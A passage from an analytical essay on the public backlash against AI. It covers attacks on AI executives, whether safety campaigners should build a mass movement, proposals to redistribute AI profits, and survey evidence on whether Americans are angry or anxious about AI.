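If the suspect's writings do explain the attack, both fear and anger played a part. Sun quotes a post in which he called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" who were gambling with the lives of readers' children. She treats the attacks on Altman as an extreme form of AI populism, though she says she doesn't know exactly what motivated the attackers. But human extinction mainly concerns people who work on AI safety, while most populists talk about jobs and power. In the Gibson case, the note shows opposition to data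 centres but not the reason for it, and police had made no arrest when The New Republic published its article. The reports give no motive for the shooting at Altman's house.

A handful of attackers is too few to show how many Americans are angry about AI, or what angry people usually do. The gleeful comments that followed on Instagram and Reddit are not much better evidence, because the people who post them are not a random sample and joking about an attack doesn't commit them to anything. Other opponents of data centres in Indianapolis used ordinary politics. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) reports that organisers with the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and other councillors in April to expect a fight at the next election.

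### Should safety campaigners build a mass movement?

Some people who want careful AI regulation hope to recruit the angry public to their cause. Seven months before the attacks, Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that this would probably do more harm than good.

Leicht mainly worries that other causes would take over the movement. Technical arguments about losing control of AI have never drawn crowds, so organisers would have to appeal to people upset about jobs, inequality or the environment. They would also need a simple demand that stays the same for years, as the Brexit campaign had. But the policies that would make AI safer keep changing with the technology, and a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would already be out of date. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits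 because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. AI safety has no comparable measure of progress, so the movement's leaders would find it hard to persuade supporters to replace an old demand with a better one.

A movement could also discredit existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks they did so partly because the public opposition looked genuine, and that it would have influenced them less if wealthy funders had organised it. Protesters' mistakes would also damage the reputations of expert groups, especially where both depend on the same donors. Leicht prefers small organisations with a specific membership and issue, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

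Transformer replies that safety campaigners have already tried relying on experts and private meetings, and that this isn't working and leaves room for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and violent individuals. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups will decide what the laws contain. Leicht fears that other causes in a coalition would push extinction risk off the agenda, but it already came last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, so a coalition might be the only way to get it into law.

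Transformer also argues that organising makes violence less likely because it gives angry people something else to do. Its evidence is that decades of climate activism have not led to many attacks on oil executives. This is only one comparison, and oil executives are less famous than Altman. Moreno-Gama had reportedly joined an activist group's chat server, which didn't prevent the attack he is accused of. But posting messages involves much less than organising a campaign.

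One of Transformer's own examples supports Leicht's argument. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

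Leicht and Transformer both want groups that start from harms people already care about, but Leicht would keep those groups separate, while Transformer would join them. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests the groups could unite around concern about concentrated power and recruit in unions, churches and town halls.

Leicht and *Artificial Debates* differ most on whether a mass movement will form. If public support for regulation stays loose and unorganised, as it was when the Senate voted in 2025, safety campaigners lose little by following Leicht's advice, and they protect their credibility. If a politician is going to build an anti-AI movement regardless, as *Artificial Debates* expects, campaigners who stay out of it will keep their reputations but have little say over its demands.

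## The case that resentment will lead to demands for redistribution

The forecasts of careful oversight and of backlash both assume that people want the government to do something about the technology itself. Many people may care more about who gets rich from AI and who loses a job. If so, they will ask for taxes on AI companies, protection at work or a share of the profits, and safety rules will do little to satisfy them. An AI system that passes every safety test can still replace an accountant, and passing the tests might make it easier to sell as a replacement.

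*The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, a 2026 essay by Precariat Musings, makes this case for the English-speaking countries. It argues that elites there shared the gains of growth fairly widely until about 1980, but have since kept most of the gains and left workers with the risks. People who remember factory closures and soaring house prices therefore don't believe they will get their share of the benefits of AI. The essay's remedies are nearly all economic, and include windfall taxes on AI profits, "data dividends", shorter working weeks, generous redundancy pay, an income floor and part-public ownership of AI companies.

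The writer adds that people in China are more cheerful about AI because their living standards have risen quickly since 1979 and they trust their elites to deliver. This comparison is weak evidence, since China differs from the United States in many other ways. A commenter objected that AI may bring huge profits to a few companies without making the whole economy much richer, which would leave less to share. The writer also concedes that America's New Deal of the 1930s required mass unemployment and elites who feared expropriation, neither of which exists yet.

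Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the Greatest Grievance Machine Ever*, gives three reasons why economic revolutions cause resentment: they disrupt established ways of doing things, make a few people extremely rich and take away other people's sense of control. Redistribution directly addresses only the second. A tax on AI fortunes would do nothing for a job applicant who was rejected by an algorithm and may want a person to read the application. Wooldridge asks how society can spread the profits beyond a small oligarchy but proposes no particular tax or benefit.

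Many people believe the rich will gain most from AI. UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI* reports a December 2025 survey in which 68% of British adults thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, while 10% thought it would benefit the working or middle class. In the same survey, 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

### Who people expect to win and lose

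Someone who expects AI to widen inequality might want higher taxes on the winners, help for the losers, or no AI. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues used a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians to study how such expectations relate to policy preferences. The polling firm YouGov ran the survey in November 2023 (Magistro 2026, *Mapping the Mindsets*). Respondents answered questions about whether AI would assist or replace workers, raise or lower wages, and lead companies to hire more or fewer people, as well as about its effects on prices and product quality.

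The researchers then sorted people with latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for hidden groups whose members tend to answer alike. It assumes that the population is a mixture of a few groups, and that each group has its own probability of giving each answer. The probability of a whole set of answers y₁ to y_J is then

P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ × P(y₁ | k) × … × P(y_J | k),

where πₖ is the share of people in group k. A computer finds the group sizes and answer probabilities that best fit the data, then works out which group each person most likely belongs to. Age, income and party play no part in the sorting, so if the groups turn out to differ in their politics, the researchers haven't built that difference in.

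Borwein, Magistro and colleagues found four groups. "Complementers" think AI will make workers more capable, and Northeastern University reports that they also expect new jobs, lower prices and higher wages. "Substituters" think AI will replace workers. The other two groups, "Skeptics" and "Uncertains", are harder to tell apart. Magistro describes Skeptics as highly doubtful of AI's promised effects, but the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* says they lack decisive views, which would also fit someone who is uncertain.

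Complementers favoured helping workers adapt, for example through retraining or wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. Substituters favoured automation taxes, heavy AI regulation and limits on immigration. They wanted to delay job losses more than to help people through them. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, adds that people who see AI as a threat may support bans on some automated systems, so this group could easily end up in the backlash camp.

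People's group also predicted how they voted, and the beliefs divided them along existing party lines. Democrats and Republicans can still both want the government to protect workers, as the polls found, while disagreeing about whether AI threatens those workers. The Substituters' preferences fit neither American party well, because automation taxes appeal more to the left and immigration limits to the right. A politician who offered both would upset many usual allies. The study can't show that beliefs about AI cause policy views, because some voters may have taken both from their party.

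Two experiments outside this survey also suggest that threatened workers would rather keep their jobs than receive compensation. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) separates policies that compensate workers from "protectionist" ones that slow technology down. People worried about technology supported slowing it, but there was little evidence that they wanted more compensation. Most respondents, though, liked new workplace technology and did not want to slow it. In a later experiment by Anelli and colleagues, workers watched a video of a language model doing the core task they performed most often. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution.

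Politicians may also misjudge what voters expect. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and finds systematic differences in how the two groups expect AI to affect companies, consumers and workers. A politician who expects AI to assist workers may offer retraining to voters who expect AI to replace workers.

### What workers want when they learn that their job is at risk

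*The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) found that people who saw a higher risk of losing work to automation wanted higher taxes and more benefits. It surveyed 4,284 American workers and jobseekers aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022. On average, respondents saw a 35% chance of losing their job, or failing to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. Those who saw no risk wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those who were certain of losing their job wanted about a third. But people who fear automation may differ in other ways, such as finding it harder to learn new skills, so this gap doesn't show that fear changes people's views on tax.

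Golin and Rauh gave about half the participants a figure for the automation risk in their own occupation and showed them how it compared with their earlier guess. The figure was the average guess of workers in that occupation in a 2020 survey, so it was no more reliable than those guesses. They told some of these participants that it came from expert economists at Oxford, and others that it came from people in jobs like theirs. The stated source made no statistically significant difference.

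What mattered was how far the news differed from what a worker already believed:

Δ = risk shown to the worker − worker's own earlier estimate.

A cashier who guessed 20% and then saw 50% would have a Δ of +30 percentage points ("points" below). A colleague who guessed 70% would have a Δ of −20 points, so the same 50% would be good news. The main results were as follows.

| Outcome | Change if Δ rises by 100 points | Effect of news at least 50 points worse than expected |
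|---|---|---|
| Preferred average income tax rate | +1.9 points | +4 points |
| Support for more income support for the poor | +9.5 points | About +10 points |
| Preferred basic income payment | Higher | More than doubled |
| Likelihood of joining a union | +6.6 points | +9.3 points |
| Likelihood of retraining or changing occupation | No clear change | No clear change |

These effects are smaller than they look, because a 100-point rise means going from expecting no risk of job loss to learning that it is certain. Such a rise moved people by 0.22 standard deviations on Golin and Rauh's combined index of redistributive views. News that was 20 points worse than expected would therefore move them by only about 0.04, on top of a rise of 0.06 from seeing any figure at all. The effect of worse-than-expected news was also only just statistically significant (t = 2.08). The doubling of the basic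 income payment may partly reflect people who had wanted no payment and now wanted a small one.

Bad news also made workers more inclined to skip the next presidential election, by about 5 points for a 100-point rise in Δ. If this also happened outside a survey, politicians would not get votes from some of the people who most wanted redistribution.

Baobao Zhang's 2019 paper, *No Rage Against the Machines*, found no such demand. In three experiments, she raised people's awareness of automation. According to Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), this neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor increased support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger threat to jobs.

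The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Zhang looked at trade, immigration and preparing workers, while Golin and Rauh found their clearest effects on taxes, cash and unions. Where the two overlap, the findings mostly agree. Golin and Rauh's participants did not become more willing to retrain, and their support for training programmes seemed to shift only when the news was far from what they expected.

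Averages can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, about 55% of the informed participants got bad news and the rest got good news, so the average Δ was only 2.4 points. Simply comparing informed and uninformed participants would have missed most of the effects. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) faced the same problem in the United States and Germany, where information about automation moved people's policy demands in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs.

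A third explanation is that people respond only when the news concerns their own job. Golin and Rauh cite an experiment by Ladreit in which information about the whole economy changed neither people's views of their own occupation nor their policy preferences. This explanation can't fully account for Zhang's result, because she also told people about their own chances of losing their jobs. But it fits a later experiment on 2,440 Americans by Menon and Zhang, who told participants that human-level AI might be close. UC Merced reports that the participants' policy preferences were essentially unchanged.

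These researchers gave people reasons to worry but did not try to make them angry, though researchers in other experiments on redistribution have. A worker who learns that their job is at risk can want better benefits for practical reasons, without resenting anyone.

Support for redistribution can rise even when people hear optimistic messages about AI. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues showed some of their 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy a made-up political statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. All three versions slightly increased support for redistribution, by similar amounts. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, people who received help from generative AI became more positive about the technology and felt no greater risk to themselves, but also became more supportive of progressive social policy.

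Such support is harder to turn into political action. About 43% of Battiston and colleagues' participants said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% did. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign. More than half of those who signed chose the balanced petition, which called for both promoting the technology and protecting workers.

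Many workers may come to fear for their jobs without hearing from a researcher or a politician. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Workers who used AI at work put it at 25%, and each additional ten hours of use a week was associated with a further 3.2 percentage points. Yet job postings and layoffs in the occupations most exposed to AI had not changed by a statistically significant amount. Demands for redistribution could therefore come before any mass unemployment, though they might fade if the layoffs never come.

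### Whether compensation wins voters back

Workers who want compensation may not reward the politicians who provide it. *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) used 20 waves of an international survey to compare countries that had responded to automation differently, for example with early retirement benefits, public services and labour regulation. Workers exposed to technological change were more likely than others to vote for the mainstream left and for right-wing populists. Differences in compensation had little effect on this pattern. Where spending and regulation did have an effect, they increased support for both.

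Gingrich explains the split by distinguishing lost income from lost social standing. Workers who lose income have a reason to vote for the left, which offers benefits, while those who lose standing are more likely to turn to the populist right, which promises to restore the world in which they had it. A laid-off typesetter with a good pension may have nearly as much money as before but no longer have a trade that other people respect. Gingrich therefore thinks governments should try to create new economic winners as well as compensate the losers.

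Other research supports the idea that status matters. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) summarises a study in which the radical right gained most from people who were just about managing and feared decline, while people already in hardship were more likely to lose interest in politics. Automation can have a large effect on elections. PRI's *The Italian job* (2022) describes research on elections from 1999 to 2015 in which exposure to automation raised the probability of voting for a radical-right party by 2.8 percentage points, compared with a usual probability of 4.8%.

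Despite Gingrich's result, cutting benefits could still be politically risky. Baccini and Sattler (2020) found that spending cuts pushed economically vulnerable voters towards populists but barely affected voters who were doing well. The two findings could both be true if people resent losing support more than they appreciate having it. Gingrich also compared countries that differ in many ways besides their welfare systems, so a new programme in any one country could have a larger effect than her averages suggest.

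*Misattributed blame* argues that workers threatened by automation often blame globalisation instead, and so demand policies that do little for them. With AI, people may make the opposite mistake and blame the technology for job losses it didn't cause. Anton Leicht told ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter and podcast, that companies already blame AI for layoffs that have little to do with it. If voters believe them, anger once directed at immigrants and foreign factories could become support for taxing AI companies.

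The people who lose their jobs may also be different this time. Leicht points out that early retirement worked reasonably well for 55-year-old steelworkers, but can't help graduates who never get a first job. He expects AI to be especially good at junior office work, and thinks voters will sympathise because so many have children who hope for office careers. A 22-year-old would mainly lose a career, which a monthly payment can't replace.

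### The proposals of 2026

Many of the proposals for AI revive older ideas. Americans argued over how to share the gains from automation in the 1960s. In 2017, the Pew Research Center found that six in ten Americans would support a guaranteed income if machines took over many human jobs, and that 58% wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines. Those respondents were imagining a distant future, but by 2026 candidates were campaigning on such measures.

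The campaigns of Tom Steyer in California and Alex Bores in New York raised the idea of a token tax. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge business customers by the number of tokens their systems process. Under a token tax, a company that used more AI would pay more tax.

Leicht thinks a tax on token spending would penalise the wrong companies, because they would pay the same whether they used AI to help employees or to replace them. Suppose the tax is 10%, and two firms with 100 employees each spend $1 million on tokens. The first keeps all its staff and uses AI to help them, while the second dismisses 50 people and saves $3 million in wages. Both pay $100,000 in tax. A third firm that avoids AI pays nothing, although it may later go bankrupt because its competitors are more productive.

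Leicht would raise the corporate income tax instead. If AI replaces workers, governments will collect less in wage taxes just as they need money for job subsidies or retraining. Corporate tax already exists, and it raises money wherever the profits appear, whether at an AI developer, a chip designer or a bank that uses AI. At the current federal rate of 21%, the second firm's $3 million saving would bring in $630,000 if the firm was profitable and kept the profit in the country. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, objected that governments usually tax things they want to discourage, and nobody wants to discourage growth. Leicht replied that governments already tax work, which nobody wants to discourage either.

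Leicht's case is stronger as economics than as politics. The second firm would still keep 79% of what it saved by laying people off, so the tax would pay for the damage without preventing much of it. The Substituters in Borwein and Magistro's survey wanted to delay job losses, so a token tax may appeal to them mainly because it slows the spread of AI.

Public shares in AI companies would give citizens a direct claim on the profits. The anti-elite essay proposes part-public ownership, and OpenAI's proposed wealth fund had a similar aim. Leicht opposes government stakes. A state that owned shares only in AI developers would earn more when those companies kept the profits and competitors stayed small, so it would have a reason to write rules in their favour. If it bought shares in every company that might benefit from AI, it would own a piece of the whole stock market, and a corporate tax would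 do much the same job more simply.

A dividend could create a similar conflict of interest among voters. If every household received a yearly payment tied to AI profits, a safety rule that delayed a profitable product would reduce everyone's payment. A dividend funded by general taxation would avoid most of this problem.

Limits on layoffs come closest to what the Substituters want. Leicht expects professions with strong lobbies to win some laws that reserve their work for humans, but he doubts they would last, because customers could switch to cheaper firms that rely on AI, or to freely available models that regulators cannot recall. He also warns against copying Germany, where strong protection against dismissal makes companies reluctant to hire. He would rather subsidise the hiring of junior workers and stop taxing human labour more heavily than AI. If AI replaced most office jobs, the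 government could expand the subsidy into a job guarantee, which might protect people's status better than a cheque would.

### Whether redistribution and safety rules compete

People who get one remedy may lose interest in another. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that this happens with offshoring, when companies move jobs abroad. Voters can ask for tariffs, which are meant to prevent the job losses, or for unemployment insurance, which pays the people who lose their jobs. In their model, the more voters want one, the less they want the other.

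The same reasoning applies to AI only when two policies address the same harm. A ban on advanced AI, or on replacing workers with it, would reduce the need for unemployment pay. A requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities would not, so a worker could want both. The two policies would still compete for legislators' attention. Leicht doubts that catastrophic risk will ever become a major electoral issue, because the most frightening accidents may come without smaller ones first to warn the public. Job losses are much easier to explain, so a busy legislature might take up a redistributive tax bill before a testing requirement.

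A shared dislike of concentrated power could bring the two causes together. UK Compass tested several ways of presenting AI regulation to British voters. Only describing it as a way to rein in the power of technology billionaires appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing populist Reform UK. Even among Reform voters, a majority preferred this to a pro-business alternative. In the United States, Wooldridge notes that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing senator Josh Hawley often sound interchangeable on the threat from AI and the need to regulate it.

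The British finding concerns how to justify regulation, so it doesn't show that Reform voters would accept higher taxes or a basic income. Trust in the state may also divide the coalition. UK Compass found that 80% of British adults distrusted the government's ability to control AI. Former Labour voters who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the Greens, while those who lacked that trust tended to move to Reform. People who distrust the state might welcome limits on billionaires but still object to giving the government more of billionaires' money to spend.

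Some laws could serve both people who want redistribution and people who want safer AI. A rule that makes developers pay for the harm their systems cause would move money from companies to victims and give companies a reason to prevent accidents. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) discusses the California governor's veto of SB-1047, a bill aimed mainly at catastrophic harm from AI, as part of a debate about how to share the benefits of AI. Supporters of such a bill could therefore present it both as protection for the public and as a limit on what rich companies can get away with.

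AI companies could also try to split the coalition by offering money in return for weaker safety rules. OpenAI has already backed both a wealth fund and a liability shield. People who mainly want a share of the profits might accept a deal that combines the two, which would leave those who mainly fear a catastrophe without their support.

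## Is the public angry about AI, anxious about it, or both?

The hope for careful oversight depends partly on the public being more anxious than angry, while the forecast of bans depends on anger. Few pollsters have asked about the two emotions separately, and the most detailed figures cover only young people. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), produced with the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures, surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 between 24 February and 4 March 2026. Participants rated their agreement with five statements beginning "Artificial intelligence makes me", each naming a different emotion, so the same person could report being both angry and anxious.

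Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that anxiety about AI was more common than anger among Gen Z, at 42% against 31%. Anxiety had hardly changed in a year, while anger had risen from 22%. Over the same year, excitement fell from 36% to 22% and hope from 27% to 18%. Curiosity was the most common of the five feelings, at 49%.

Anxiety and anger were much more common among people who never use AI (60% anxious, 59% angry) than among daily users (28% and 18%). Non-users made up 19% of the sample but, on these figures, about 36% of the angry people. Some may avoid AI because they are angry about it, and others may be angry partly because they get nothing out of it. Daily users' anger had not changed significantly since 2025, so most of the increase in anger probably came from people who use AI less often.

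Zach Hrynowski, a senior education researcher at Gallup, told Axios that the rise in anger may come from worsening prospects for entry-level workers. He pointed out that the oldest people in the survey were the angriest, and suggested that people in mid-career feel less threatened. Among the young people with jobs, 48% thought the risks of AI at work outweighed the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier. But the age difference could have another cause, since school pupils use AI more than the older participants (56% use it at least weekly, against 48%) and frequent users are less angry.

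The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also casts some doubt on Hrynowski's explanation. In February and March 2026, 29% of adults under 30 were worried about losing their job or hours to AI, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49, so people in mid-career evidently do feel threatened. Young people could still be angry about entry-level jobs, because graduates who can't find a first job wouldn't be worried about losing one. When Annenberg asked that summer about AI's effect on employment in general, 69% of adults under 30 expected it to be negative, more than in any older group.

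### How many people feel both

Gallup's totals leave open how many people are angry without being anxious. If A is the percentage who are anxious, G the percentage who are angry and B the percentage who are both, then

max(0, A + G − 100) ≤ B ≤ min(A, G).

In the whole sample, 42% were anxious (A) and 31% were angry (G). These shares add up to less than 100%, so it is possible that nobody felt both emotions. Every angry person may also have been anxious. The share who were angry but not anxious, G − B, could therefore be anything from 0 to 31%. The same calculation gives the following ranges for non-users and daily users.

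| Group | Anxious | Angry | Both | Only angry | Only anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 14 to 29 | 42% | 31% | 0–31% | 0–31% | 11–42% |
| Daily users | 28% | 18% | 0–18% | 0–18% | 10–28% |
| Never use AI | 60% | 59% | 19–59% | 0–40% | 1–41% |

The last row slightly narrows the range in the first. Non-users were 19% of the sample, and at least 19% of them felt both emotions, so at least 4% of all the young people felt both. That means at most 27% of all the young people were angry but not anxious.

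Since angry people are often anxious too, the true overlap is probably well above that minimum. If the two feelings about AI were as closely correlated as the two tendencies were among Lerner and Keltner's students (0.48), the overlap would be

B = 0.42 × 0.31 + 0.48 × √(0.42 × 0.58 × 0.31 × 0.69) ≈ 0.24.

About 24% of young people would then feel both anxious and angry, 18% only anxious and 7% only angry. These figures are an illustration, since the students answered questions about their general temperament rather than about AI.

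Even an exact count of the people who are both angry and anxious wouldn't show which emotion is stronger in more people. Suppose the 24% figure is right. If everyone in that group is more anxious than angry, anxiety is the stronger emotion for 42% of people and anger for 7%. If they are all more angry than anxious, anger is stronger for 31% and anxiety for 18%.

The rise since 2025 is hard to interpret for the same reason. The newly angry may be people who were already anxious, or people who previously felt neither emotion. On Marcus's theory, anxiety would loosen the first group's party loyalties while anger would strengthen them. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) similarly argues that nearly all research on attitudes to AI looks for relationships between variables across a whole sample, and so misses groups who combine their concerns in different ways.

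### What pollsters asked adults

Several polls in 2026 asked American adults how they felt about AI but did not offer anger as an answer. They include Pew Research Center (2026), YouGov's *AI* (2026), Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), Navigator Research's October survey and a CNN poll described in The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026).

| Poll | What people could answer | Result |
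|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March–April | Any of ten feelings | 54% cautious, 47% concerned, 38% sceptical, 23% scared |
| Verasight, June | Agree or disagree, separately, that they felt anxious and excited | 61% anxious, 48% excited |
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% both |
| CNN, September | More fearful and concerned, or more hopeful and excited | About 75% more fearful and concerned |
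| Navigator Research, October | More anxious, more hopeful, or equally both | 40% more anxious, 27% more hopeful, 26% both |

None of these results can show that anger is rare. Someone angry about AI would probably tell Pew they were more concerned than excited, and CNN that they were more fearful than hopeful. In YouGov's poll only 2% chose "none of the above", but an angry person could easily have ticked "concerned" or "sceptical" instead.

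A survey question that leaves anger off its list of emotions can also miss a change in mood. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used the same question a year earlier and found the same shares of respondents cautious (54%) and concerned (47%). Yet over roughly that period, Gallup found anger rising among young people.

Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. Verasight's 61% for adults and Gallup's 42% for young people don't show that adults are more anxious, because Gallup let people answer "neither agree nor disagree" and Verasight did not. Many undecided people will agree if they have to choose a side. Verasight's totals for anxiety and excitement also add up to 109%, so at least 9% of adults felt both, which a poll that made them pick one would have missed.

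Navigator's question best shows who is anxious. Men were evenly split, with 34% more anxious and 35% more hopeful, but 45% of women were more anxious and only 21% more hopeful. More mothers were anxious than hopeful, while the reverse was true of fathers. As in Gallup's survey, anxiety was much more common among people who rarely or never used AI (58%) than among frequent users (26%).

Money worries also seem to contribute to anxiety about AI. Of people who were uneasy about their own finances or the national economy, 49% were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29% of people who felt confident about either. Some of the anxiety about AI that pollsters record may therefore be incidental emotion, carried over from worries about money.

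How a pollster recruits respondents can affect the results as much as the question does. Roser excluded every poll of online volunteers from his comparison. In one such poll that he cites, a fifth of American adults under 30 agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth. Pew then put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, and only 3% agreed. Verasight recruits partly at random and partly through online targeting, so its figures deserve more caution than Pew's or Gallup's.

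Journalists often describe a poll in emotional terms when the pollster asked about something else:

- Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) rests on a question about whether AI was having a good or bad effect on society. The share who thought it bad had reached 39%. In the same poll, 73% thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. This is a judgement about blame, which appraisal theories associate more with anger than with anxiety.
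- Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of adults saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. People can believe this without being terrified, and Jain's finding that few such voters rank AI among their top issues suggests that many aren't.
- Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites polls on whether young people feel hopeful, whether AI is advancing too fast and whether people view it negatively. None of those questions measured hate.

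Most polls of adults did not measure anger, and the Rutgers survey is the main exception. It found that 30% were angry, almost the same as Gallup's 31%, so anger is probably not confined to the young. But the overlap between anger and worry is just as uncertain as in Gallup's survey. Between 0% and 30% of adults could be angry without being worried.

### Evidence from outside the United States

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a British survey in which Deltapoll asked 2,055 adults in June 2026 to choose words for how they felt about AI. Baby boomers were more likely to choose "angry" and "nervous", while younger generations described themselves as "confident" and "excited". If job prospects were the main cause of anger everywhere, we would expect younger people to be angrier, since many boomers have retired. Gallup surveyed nobody over 29, so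 the oldest Americans could also be angrier than the young.

When British people used their own words, they mostly expressed fear. The UK government's earlier survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found that "scary", "worry" and "unsure" were common. This is some evidence that anger was not a leading emotion then, because respondents were free to mention it. The survey is weak evidence of how people feel in 2026, after three more years of news about AI.

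British polls also show how much a single word can change the result. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports that 41% of people agreed in April 2026 that they were afraid of AI. But Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that products using AI made 62% nervous, and Diffusion's *UK Compass* found that 69% were concerned about the future of AI. Many people who are nervous or concerned apparently wouldn't call themselves afraid.

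People in Britain and the United States feel worse about AI than people in most other countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that across 32 countries, 50% were nervous about AI products and 51% were excited. It says that in many cases the same people felt both, although the totals alone require almost no overlap. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that across 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited and 42% were equally concerned and excited.

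Americans who use AI often are less anxious about it, but Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Possible explanations are that rich countries have more office jobs to lose, or that their calmer citizens take up AI first. Getting more people to use AI may therefore not make a country less worried.

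### What people are angry at

The same person may be frightened of one thing about AI and angry about another. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to questions in March and April, and researchers then sorted the recordings. When asked how they felt about AI in general, respondents most often gave concerned but mixed answers.

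Two later questions drew much stronger reactions. One described how Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had created and shared sexualised images of women and children. The largest group of respondents, 34%, expressed outrage and disgust, and many people blamed Musk personally. The other question quoted an AI executive's prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs, and the most common response was fear.

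Appraisal theories predict this difference. The Grok question described something that had already happened, with a named owner and obvious victims, while the jobs question described an uncertain future with no clear culprit. But the wording also pushed people towards these reactions. Few people would respond calmly to a question about sexualised images of children, and 13% had not heard of the incident. The answers show that AI can make people very angry, but they don't show that people were angry before Slingshot polled them.

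Most people don't seem to be angry at a particular AI company, because they know too little about the companies to tell them apart. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), a February survey of 1,741 voters, found that 63% had never heard of Anthropic. OpenAI was better known and widely disliked, with 15% viewing it favourably and 46% unfavourably. For its chatbot, ChatGPT, the figures were 23% favourable and 34% unfavourable, so some people evidently dislike the company more than the product.

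Other people in the Change Research survey resented being made to use AI, such as AI answers in search engines and features they couldn't switch off. Their complaint is against companies that gave them no choice, and a safety test wouldn't address it. The people who avoided AI were disproportionately over 65 and leaned Republican, which fits the British finding about boomers.

Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in early 2026 and again that summer, and found that opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Heavy users of AI opposed local data centres almost as much as non-users did (60% compared with 64%). Much of this opposition must therefore come from something other than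 dislike of AI itself, such as electricity bills or noise.

Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* speculates that hostility to the industry may be partly hostility to its very rich owners. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in 2026, 52% of voters saw large technology companies as a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47% said the opposite. In 2019, 58% had chosen government and 35% technology companies. However, a threat can cause fear as well as anger, and the question wasn't about AI alone.

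Some of the blame falls on government. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% thought it had done too little to regulate AI. Polling on feelings about employers is harder to find, even though an employer usually decides whether AI replaces someone. "Angry about AI" could describe a clerk who loses her job to a chatbot whether she is angry at her manager, the chatbot's maker or the politicians who allowed it.

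Political Wire's *The American Rebellion Against AI Is Gaining Steam* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal summary saying that consumers resent energy prices, workers fear for their jobs and parents worry about their children. This division is plausible, but the polls can confirm only parts of it. Annenberg asked people about a data centre in their area without separating those who already live near one. Creative workers, who have some of the most specific complaints against AI companies, barely appear in general polls. In YouGov's sample of 1,099 adults, about 2%, or some 22 people, worked in media, marketing, advertising, public relations or sales, too few to change the overall result much even if all of them were furious.

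### What a better survey would ask

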